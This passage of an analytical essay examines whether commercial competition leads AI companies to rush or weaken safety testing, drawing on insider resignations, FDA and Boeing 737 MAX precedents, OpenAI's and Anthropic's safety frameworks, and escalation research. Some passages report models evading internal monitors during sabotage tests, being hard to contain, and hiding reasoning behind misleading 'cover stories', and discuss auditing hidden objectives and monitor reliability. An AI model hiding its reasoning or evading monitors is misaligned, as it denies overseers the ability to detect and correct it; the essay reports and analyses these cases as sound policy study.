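Companies have since published safety reports more promptly. Google published a report on severe risks with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and xAI released a model card alongside Grok 4.1 that month. OpenAI published a system card with Astra. Since January 2026, a Californian law has also required large developers to report on a new frontier model by the day they release it, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations,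 so a company can still exempt a smaller model, much as OpenAI exempted GPT-4.1. The law also lets developers decide how long to test, so a report published on time can still describe rushed tests.

### What insiders saw and what they fear

Former employees can describe what happens before a report appears. When Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike saw that shortage himself, and it shows how a company can favour products without overruling any particular test result.

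David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026). He resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his complaint as about culture rather than a missing rule. He thought that a company hurrying from launch to launch could not follow the rules he had helped write with enough care.

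Robinson's explanation was that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his claim that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which he said grow as the models become more capable. Managers who expect to learn about a model's faults from its users will think a short test before release is adequate, and they won't feel that they are overriding safety testing. Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

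Robinson's example of failure, the break-in at Hugging Face, happened during testing and not because OpenAI had released a model too early. He also described his former colleagues as people who "try to make good choices". His testimony is strong evidence of hurry, but his view that the hurry left too little care is an expert's judgement, which OpenAI disputes. The company replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). That same week, OpenAI shelved a planned Astra launch because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that launch dates always override safety testing.

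Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a few weeks earlier, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that Harici (2026) reproduces. According to The Business Journal (2026), he said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Pretraining comes long before a release decision, so Coxon could observe how fast the companies were moving and what his colleagues believed. His central claim, that the companies are gambling with people's lives, is a prediction about more powerful AI, not an account of executives ignoring a failed test.

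Some commenters on Robinson's essay suspected financial motives and wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. That suspicion fits Coxon badly, since he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A former employee who has become rich can still accurately describe how the company tests its models.

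*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report published by Axios in November, has the largest group of witnesses, more than two dozen anonymous people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought that executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were.

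The sources described model behaviour that staff had observed in tests, but their comments about profit concerned a choice that executives had not yet made. At the time of the report, the companies were holding the models back, partly because they had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Mills' reporting therefore supports the companies' case as well as the critics'. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

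The anonymous employees also described a debate about keeping the strongest models for internal use only. Competition could then override safety even if the company released nothing, because a company that uses a dangerous model to speed up its own research gains on its rivals without the public knowing. Anthropic's spokesperson partly conceded the point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

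Insiders rarely provide the details needed to establish whether competition overrode safety testing, partly because few of them know enough and partly because they can lose their jobs for disclosing information. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety work was so divided up that "I could never really tell what we had promised". In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, objected that nobody could judge the dismissals without knowing what kind of information was involved, 凤凰网 reported. No public evidence connects the three to a suppressed test result, but their colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they disclose.

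On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio urged the employees who care most about safety to quit. If he is right that survival forces every company to race, these employees cannot change much from inside. But if the fear of losing researchers contributed to OpenAI's August pause, as Freedman thought, an employee who might leave can put pressure on a company each time it prepares a launch. A former employee can speak more freely about past launches but will not see later test results.

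### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Nobody has published data on whether AI models that are tested for less time cause more harm. Medicine has a longer record of reviews under time pressure. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. For ordinary applications, the target became to decide on 90% within ten months.

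In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues, Zucker and Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before one of these deadlines with drugs approved at other times. They looked for serious problems after approval, including withdrawals from the market for safety reasons and "black box" warnings, the strongest the FDA puts on a drug's label.

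They originally found such problems in 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA pointed out errors in the data, and Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but accused the agency of missing many itself. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. This made the risk near a deadline about three times as high, down from nearly five times. The corrected percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few more warnings could change the result noticeably.

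The study links later harm to drug approvals made as a deadline approaches. It does not show that shorter reviews miss more dangers, since a drug approved in the ninth month of a ten-month review has had more time than one approved in the sixth. Reviewers who still have doubts in the ninth month may approve a drug that they would have kept questioning if they had no deadline.

The difficulty of some applications could also explain the safety problems. Difficult applications take longer to review, so they tend to be approved near the deadline, and difficult drugs may be more dangerous however they are reviewed. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees also suggested that deadlines had interfered with the last stage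 of deliberation. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but the studies can't rule it out because the FDA did not assign deadlines at random.

The comparison supports the complaint about GPT-4o better than the complaint about o3. GPT-4o's launch date was fixed and staff had to reach a verdict before it, much like FDA reviewers in the ninth month. The o3 testers objected mainly that they had too little time to gather evidence. FDA reviewers mostly assess trials the drug company has already finished, whereas a model's testers have to produce the evidence themselves, so an early launch date can deprive them of both data and time to think. An AI company can also move its launch date far more easily than the FDA can change a deadline it has agreed with the drug industry.

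### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a better-documented case of rivalry distorting a safety review. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. After an 18-month investigation, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its staff's findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

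In 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered large numbers of the A320neo, a new, more fuel-efficient version of the short-haul jet made by Boeing's rival Airbus. Boeing responded by putting new engines on the 737, which was quicker than designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

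Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the older 737 would not need expensive simulator training for the new one. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots did need it. Boeing could therefore lose one of the plane's main selling points if safety reviewers looked closely at MCAS. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS as an extension of an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They were trying to get a more lenient review, which is closer to absorption than to override.

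Boeing also did too little in response to a warning from its own tests. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, about the result. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and kept the assumption.

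The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees whose job was to represent the agency's interests. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey is directly relevant to AI companies because the people who run their safety tests also work for the firm that wants to launch. An employee with an unwelcome result to report may soften it even if management hasn't asked for that.

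Boeing said the plane met the certification requirements, and the FAA agreed. The committee thought this compliance made the problem worse, because the plane had still crashed twice. A company can complete every required review and still suppress the most important result if the people under pressure choose what the reviewers see.

The committee's account has limits as evidence about competition. Its Democratic majority's staff wrote it after two disasters, when every ignored warning looked important, and no one has investigated as thoroughly any aircraft that was also rushed because of competition but flew safely. Poor engineering assumptions might have survived even on a relaxed schedule. But the investigators had internal emails, contracts and test records, which show in detail how commercial promises influenced safety work. Outsiders have no comparable record for any AI launch, so they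 can show that AI companies face the same kind of pressure but not that it has had the same effect.

### How to tell an override from a faster test

A seven-day safety test may mean that competition has overridden testing, or it may be a real improvement on a six-month test. Which it is depends partly on what the company planned. If the company listed its required tests before choosing a launch date, an auditor could check whether it had finished them all by launch day. If it hadn't, the release would count as an override, even if the testers had been working for months. A company that removed tests from the list after setting the date would have to explain what had replaced them.

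Testers can complete every test on a list and still miss a danger if the tests are weak. Suppose that testers have the same chance of finding a hidden ability on each day of searching and take 60 days on average, about as long as GPT-4's testers needed to notice some of its dangerous capabilities. Their chance of finding it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/60), which is about 95% for a six-month test and 11% for a seven-day test. To reach 95% in a week, they would have to search about 26 times as fast.

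Real testers find obvious dangers early, so this simple model probably underestimates the value of a week's work. For hacking tests, a company might well achieve a 26-fold increase by running many automated attempts at once. It could not do the same with a study in which novices spend several weeks learning a laboratory technique, unless it found another measurement that reliably predicted the study's result.

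Companies could check their shorter tests against known dangers. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. This suggests that a team with good access might learn more in a few days than a team without it would in months.

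OpenAI could run the same kind of trial on its release tests. It could plant dangerous abilities in several experimental models, give one group of testers a week and another six months, and publish what each group missed. If both groups found the same abilities, the eight people who spoke to the Financial Times would have much weaker grounds for complaint, but if the one-week group missed abilities that the other found, OpenAI could no longer attribute its shorter tests to efficiency alone.

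## The case that competition changes the safety criteria themselves

A company that wants to launch on time can change the safety criterion its model has to meet, rather than rush its tests or ignore their results. If it amends the criterion first, it can launch the same model without breaking its own rules. On this view, competition affects release decisions mostly by changing the criteria. The evidence comes mainly from the companies' own policies. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to lower its requirements after a careless release by a rival. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, partly because it could not count on its rivals to pause too.

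### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's clause allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in an area of risk if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release could greatly increase the danger to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that danger. For example, if a terrorist can get help making a pathogen from a rival's model, a refusal from ChatGPT prevents much less harm.

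OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions for adjusting the company's safety requirements in response to a rival. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and the full framework requires it to share information to support that claim.

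Public acknowledgement would make this form of absorption unusually easy to see. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and it has put no number on a "meaningful" increase in risk. The minimum standard also depends on the rival, so OpenAI could lower its safeguards a long way if the rival were very careless. Critics objected to the clause within a day or so of its publication (Fortune, 2025). *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches that conclusion by examining which actions the whole framework requires and which it only encourages or allows.

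The clause permits OpenAI to lower its requirements, but does not prove that it has released a model under lower ones. Rivals can also influence a release without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have already crossed the same threshold and the public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI did not attach the four conditions to this step. The group could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because a similar model is already on sale. OpenAI would not have to announce a change in its requirements, although its published reasoning for the release might reveal one.

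A rival's release has less effect on the biological threshold itself. Because OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, a new model can still count as High even if competitors' models offer the same help.

In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its framework. It argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and was better handled through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune noted that studies had found chatbots highly persuasive, though that ability is not necessarily dangerous. Under the framework, a bad result on persuasion can no longer stop a release. But OpenAI did not give competition as a reason, so this change supports the critics' view less than the clause on rivals does.

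### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Higher levels required stronger protections, and Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying deployment if its models advanced faster than it could put those protections in place.

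Anthropic planned to test a model during training each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and every three months to catch other improvements. It designed the tests to give a warning well before the model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, the company would write a better one and update the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and built its security measures. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

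Anthropic did not count other companies' language models when it measured the risk from its own. It explained that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk from its own models acceptable. It said it might substantially loosen its safety restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible.

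The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception. Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. An ordinary competitor could therefore trigger an exception that had previously required something like a rogue state.

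### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Question | First policy, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What if protections are not ready? | Pause training or delay deployment | Explain in a Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks; promise a delay only in two situations |
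| Who must meet the strictest standards? | Anthropic | The industry; Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Do rivals' models count? | No, except in an extreme emergency | Yes, but the board and the Trust must approve if the argument plays a major role |
| When does Anthropic define later protections? | Before it trains a model at the level below | It recommends arguments that developers should be able to make, not lists of protections |
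| How does it prepare for stricter standards? | Keep enough money to survive a pause | Publish safety goals that are "not hard commitments" |

An appendix sets out how competitors affect Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic's promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the pace of 2018 to 2024. The first promise applies when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

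The second promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It also promises a "significant effort" to match any clearly better safeguard a competitor has adopted, if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do this.

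The appendix does not commit Anthropic to a delay in a close race against a careless competitor. Suppose two competitors have highly capable models, and only one can show it has contained the risk. Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are safe, so neither promise applies. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Both promises depend on clear or strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic is free to continue when it is uncertain.

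Some promises do not depend on competitors, including the Risk Reports and the promise to maintain or improve the level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic has promised that if its models reach the threshold for automated research, it will keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development and submit its reports to at least one outside reviewer. Version 3.0 weakened the company's promises about more capable models, but Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any protection already in place.

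Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, it added that it might pause in cases the appendix does not cover, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Another April update let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. A May update changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model used to cross it by significantly helping an expert-backed team, but must now be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

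The latest of these versions also redefines "highly capable". A model now qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly accelerated research but other factors kept overall progress steady. The definition matters for competition because it determines when the appendix's promises to delay begin.

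### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic defended version 3.0 by arguing that one company cannot make AI safe alone. It said that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is persuasive if a less careful company would replace Anthropic at the frontier, but any competing company could make the same argument.

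Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had acted slowly, and that a single company might be unable to meet the later standards. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the later levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. An easy definition would have been the clearest case of absorption, and outsiders would have found it harder to detect than an open rewrite.

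The old promise also put pressure on the people assessing a model to conclude that it had not crossed a threshold, because finding that it had could force Anthropic to pause. Without the threat of a pause, they may be more candid. But the same argument applies to any safety criterion that can stop a release, so it can't justify removing all such criteria.

Anthropic's defenders can also point out that the first version of the policy already included a process for changing it. However, Anthropic had expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test. A reader in 2023 would have had little reason to expect Anthropic to remove the pause.

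Anthropic had also encouraged people to take the promise literally. Its 2023 statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the policy as measures "that we are unilaterally adopting" and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In May 2025, seven months after adding the exception for competitors, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

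The two commentators nevertheless came to view version 3.0 more favourably after first reacting negatively. They preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, and they valued the new Risk Reports. They were also less worried than other critics because they had never thought a pause likely. This partly supports the objection, since a promise that informed readers did not expect Anthropic to keep was a weak safety gate. Anthropic did still delay pretraining in November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise, because it had not met a standard it had set itself.

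### How two companies can lower the bar in turn

Eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks by early 2026, many modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that some will use version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework as an excuse to weaken their own. A rule that depends on what rivals do can also lower standards even if no one rewrites it.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional company from earlier, has a rival called Norwick. Larkfield's model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and Norwick's refuses 93%. Each company may lower its standard if the other's safeguards look weaker, as long as its own refusal rate stays one percentage point above its estimate of the other's. Each knows all of its own safeguards but only some of its rival's, so it underestimates the rival's refusal rate by five points.

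Larkfield estimates Norwick's rate at 88% and lowers its own to 89%. Norwick then estimates Larkfield's rate at 84% and lowers its own to 85%. Larkfield responds by lowering its rate to 81%, and Norwick follows with 77%. Neither company has knowingly become the less careful of the two, but the share of dangerous requests that succeed has risen from 5% to 19% at Larkfield and from 7% to 23% at Norwick.

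With accurate information, Larkfield could have dropped only to 94%, and Norwick could not have lowered its standard at all. OpenAI's promise to share information about its safeguards could therefore prevent much of this decline, especially if its rivals did the same. Accurate information would not prevent a decline if a third company's model refused only 40% of requests, because Larkfield and Norwick could then both drop to 41%. Under OpenAI's clause, they would first have to judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. They might reason that attackers could already use the third company's model, but this would be a poor argument if their own models were more capable or had many more users.

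Anthropic's appendix works in the opposite direction. Williams and Freund observe that the old policy started with high standards and allowed Anthropic to lower them if competitors did not follow, while the new one starts with lower standards and raises them if competitors do better or Anthropic has a clear lead. If Larkfield and Norwick both adopted the appendix and could both prove their models were safe, each would have to keep up with the other. If neither could, and neither was clearly ahead, the appendix would not require either to delay. Both would then meet their commitments, although each might have accepted a stricter standard if the other had moved first.

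### Who has to prove what

Safety tests often fail to establish whether a model is dangerous, and the release decision then depends on the company's default. One rule is to release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, and another is to hold it unless someone shows that it is safe. Suppose that under the first rule the company holds a model only if testers are at least 95% sure it is dangerous, and under the second it releases a model only if they put the chance of danger at 5% or less. If testers put the chance at 30%, the company would release the model under the first rule and hold it under the second. A company under competitive pressure could switch from the second rule to the first without changing its capability thresholds or tests.

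Biological risk is an example of how wide the uncertain range can be. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high, either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

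Both companies have treated uncertainty about capabilities cautiously. Anthropic applied its level 3 protections in May 2025 without proof that its models needed them. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, as it did with Astra in August. This approach lets a company release a model with stronger safeguards instead of choosing between an immediate release and an indefinite hold. But it works only while adequate safeguards exist. Without them, requiring proof of safety could stop releases for years. Anthropic's appendix instead puts the burden of proof on the case for delay, requiring strong evidence about competitors before the company commits to one.

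Monitors that miss some dangerous behaviour create the same problem. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tests, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that a model is safe. If testers start with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and their monitor catches 90% of dangerous models and never raises false alarms, then a test with no alarm reduces that chance to about 2%. If the monitor catches only half of dangerous models, the chance is still about 11%. A company that releases only models with a risk below 5% should release the model in the first case and hold it in the second. A company that holds models only when they are proven dangerous would release it in both cases. That company would also find it easier to release models as they became harder to monitor, because its monitors would raise fewer alarms.

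### When a revision is learning

Companies should sometimes change their criteria, because a test may measure the wrong thing or a rule may take up time that testers could use better. A revision is more likely to reflect learning if the reason for it concerns the quality of the test and would still apply if the company had no rivals. It is more likely to reflect competitive pressure if the company already has the result, wants to release the model, and mainly objects to the burden of complying. Anthropic's first policy guarded against this by requiring a pause before the company replaced an overcautious test, so that it could not continue training while it wrote an easier one.

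In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval between tests to six months. Anthropic (2026) still publishes its explanation that the extra days had improved the tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. The change looks mostly like learning, because the company admitted the breach and its reason concerned the quality of the tests. However, a model can become more capable during a longer interval.

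Anthropic made a more suspicious change in May 2025, when it amended its level 3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It explained that biological misuse was more likely to come from many users tricking a model than from an employee stealing the model's weights. That argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on what rivals do. But the amendment made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first applied level 3 protections, and outsiders can't tell whether the company would have made the same change a year earlier.

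The February 2026 rewrite contains a similar case. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

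Anthropic had already judged that Opus 4.6 passed the old test, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so that release did not depend on the rewrite. But the rewrite removed the test for later models, which Anthropic expected would be increasingly difficult to pass with confidence. That uncertainty was a good reason to improve the test but a weaker reason to raise the threshold. Anthropic could show that it was learning by reporting how each later model would have done under the old threshold.

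## The case that sunk costs and momentum carry projects past reviews

A company might release an unsafe model even if it had no rivals. Managers often continue a project despite evidence that they should stop, which researchers call escalation of commitment. One possible cause is sunk cost, meaning money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. Others include pride, optimism about the project and a desire to finish it. By the time testers examine a completed AI model, the company has paid to train it and may have planned its launch, so blocking the release would mean halting a project already under way.

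Money that a company has already spent should not influence its next decision. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional AI company, has spent $800 million on a model that needs another $50 million of work and will then earn $40 million. Finishing the model would lose $10 million, however much Larkfield had already spent. A manager who insists on finishing it so that the $800 million isn't wasted would lose that additional $10 million.

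### How weak projects survived at Sony Ericsson

In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) reviewed how Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker, allocated resources to its innovation projects. They found that projects escalated despite the company's stage-gate process, and they found the same pattern in data from a second company.

Early on, uncertainty made a project's business case (the forecast of costs and sales that justifies it) hard to disprove, because nobody can show that a sales forecast is wrong before there is a product to sell. *Rational versus intuitive gatekeeping*, a study of how reviewers judge new products, also places the likely start of escalation at this stage, when ambiguity makes it hard to tell hopeless projects from promising ones. An AI company is in a similar position during pretraining. If managers assume that adequate safeguards will be ready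 by launch, testers can't prove them wrong because the model isn't finished.

Information that could disprove the business case became easier to obtain later, but by then people were focused on completing the project, which discouraged them from updating the case. Researchers have seen something similar in computer projects, where Keil, Mann and Rai thought the best explanation for escalation was a "completion effect", in which finishing the project replaces making money as the goal (cited in Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, *Stuck in the Past*, 2006).

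When a team did revise its business case downwards, the bad news attracted more attention within the organisation, which appeared to make the company less likely to stop the project. This is surprising, because stage-gate reviews are supposed to work by bringing bad news to people who can act on it. Perhaps these people tried to rescue the project instead. But a company also pays most attention to the projects it cares about most, and it would be reluctant to stop those with or without the extra attention. It is hard to tell these explanations apart using the records of two companies.

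Sony Ericsson was also competing with several other phone makers, so its history does not prove that projects escalate without rivals. But none of the three mechanisms depends on competition. A monopolist's engineers, for example, could become just as absorbed in finishing a product.

Companies can also stop too many projects. *Get fat fast*, a study of projects whose workload firms usually underestimate at the start, examines whether stage-gate reviews cancel some that would have succeeded. A company that cancelled every project with a bad forecast would lose good products, so continuing a project after a poor review is not automatically a mistake. To show that managers persist when they should stop, researchers need a case where they know what the right decision was.

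### Experiments with failing products

Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, gave 285 business people from executive MBA programmes an imaginary product to develop. They all received the same discouraging information about how the product would perform, and decided at three successive stages whether to continue. Schmidt varied whether participants were personally responsible for starting the project, whether the product was highly innovative, and whether the information came from a credible source.

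Participants were generally more willing to continue a project if they had started it or if the product was innovative. The credibility of the source made no difference, though Schmidt had expected it to. This is a reason to doubt that better-qualified testers alone would change many of AI companies' release decisions if the people who receive the results can still discount them.

*Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* (Schmidt and Calantone, 1998) compared managers who considered a new kind of product with managers who considered an existing one that the company had made slightly smaller and cheaper. Both groups received the same forecasts, which fell further below the company's targets at each stage. The managers with the innovative product were still more optimistic, more committed and more likely to take it all the way to market. Calantone had supervised Schmidt's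 dissertation, and the two designs are so similar that the results should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

The managers' extra optimism might not be a bias. Sales forecasts are less reliable for a new kind of product than for a smaller version of an old one, so a sensible manager might give a bad forecast less weight. Frontier AI models are innovative, and their developers may give them the same benefit of the doubt. When the forecast concerns safety, though, unreliable information is a reason for more caution, because the model could be more dangerous than it appeared in tests.

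Schmidt's results also provide some evidence against unstoppable momentum, because commitment to the failing product generally fell from one stage to the next. If sunk cost were the main force, commitment should have risen as the imaginary company spent more, unless the worsening news outweighed the effect of that spending. The results may differ from what happened at Sony Ericsson because of how people learned the bad news. Schmidt gave it to participants at every stage, while a company's staff have to look for it and update their own forecasts. If so, an AI company could reduce escalation by having its testers report at fixed points, whether or not anyone asks for the results.

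Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin designed their experiment so that one decision was correct. They recruited 142 participants, about two thirds of them full-time MBA students and the rest middle managers. Each read about a company that could spend $2.5 million on machinery to launch an improved valve for large trucks. An analyst's report was encouraging, and nearly everyone favoured the launch.

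The participants then learned that over the next two years the market had grown faster than expected, but the valve's share of it was much lower because of a production problem that the company could not fix. According to the analyst, market share accounted for 70% of the product's financial success and market growth for only 8%. The company could sell the equipment for a guaranteed sum, substantially more than it could expect to earn by continuing. Researchers had earlier shown the financial information from a similar version of the case to 20 academic experts, and all of them chose to stop.

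Biyalogorsky and colleagues excluded 12 people who had been against the launch or too pessimistic to support it. Of the remaining 130 participants, 68 (52%) chose to continue. The researchers had expected personal involvement to explain much of this. Some participants had made the launch decision themselves, with the promise of a fast route to senior management if the product succeeded, and had then run it. Others had only given anonymous opinions to a boss who made the decision, and had worked on something else for two years. People in this second group often chose to continue too.

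The researchers concluded that early optimism had distorted how people read the new information. In their model, a manager's updated view of the valve's market share has three ingredients:

updated view = *a* × new information + *b* × earlier view of market share + *c* × earlier opinion of the whole product

A careful manager can use the first two, because old evidence about market share may still be relevant. But *c* should be zero, because liking a product is not evidence about how many people bought it. Biyalogorsky and colleagues estimated that *c* was above zero for both market share and market growth, although the market share estimate was only just statistically significant. Participants also gave more importance to whatever had gone well and less to whatever had gone badly, even though they had learned nothing new about which factors mattered.

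The experiment is less convincing on whether involvement in the launch decision matters. The odds of continuing were about 2.3 times as high for people who had made that decision. After the researchers controlled for everyone's updated beliefs, the figure was still about 2.2, but it was now too uncertain to rule out no effect. So people can persist with a project they did not start, but having started it may well make them more likely to persist, as Schmidt's larger experiment suggests.

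None of these experiments varied how much money the imaginary company had already spent, so they can't show how much of the persistence came from sunk cost. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) noted in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis of the causes of escalation, that researchers had proposed various explanations over more than 35 years. Sunk cost is one of them, but the valve experiment better supports optimism as the explanation.

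### When the product works but is unsafe

All of these products were failing commercially, and managers continued with them even though the companies would have made more money by stopping. A capable AI model with a safety problem is different because customers would pay to use it. A theory of escalation isn't needed to explain why a company would release it, since its managers may have calculated correctly that the company would gain while other people would bear most of the risk.

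The research therefore applies most directly to the performance gate. A company that has spent months training a model may release it even if it is disappointing, much as the participants kept selling the valve. The research applies less directly to the safety gate, because the commercial case for release may be excellent there.

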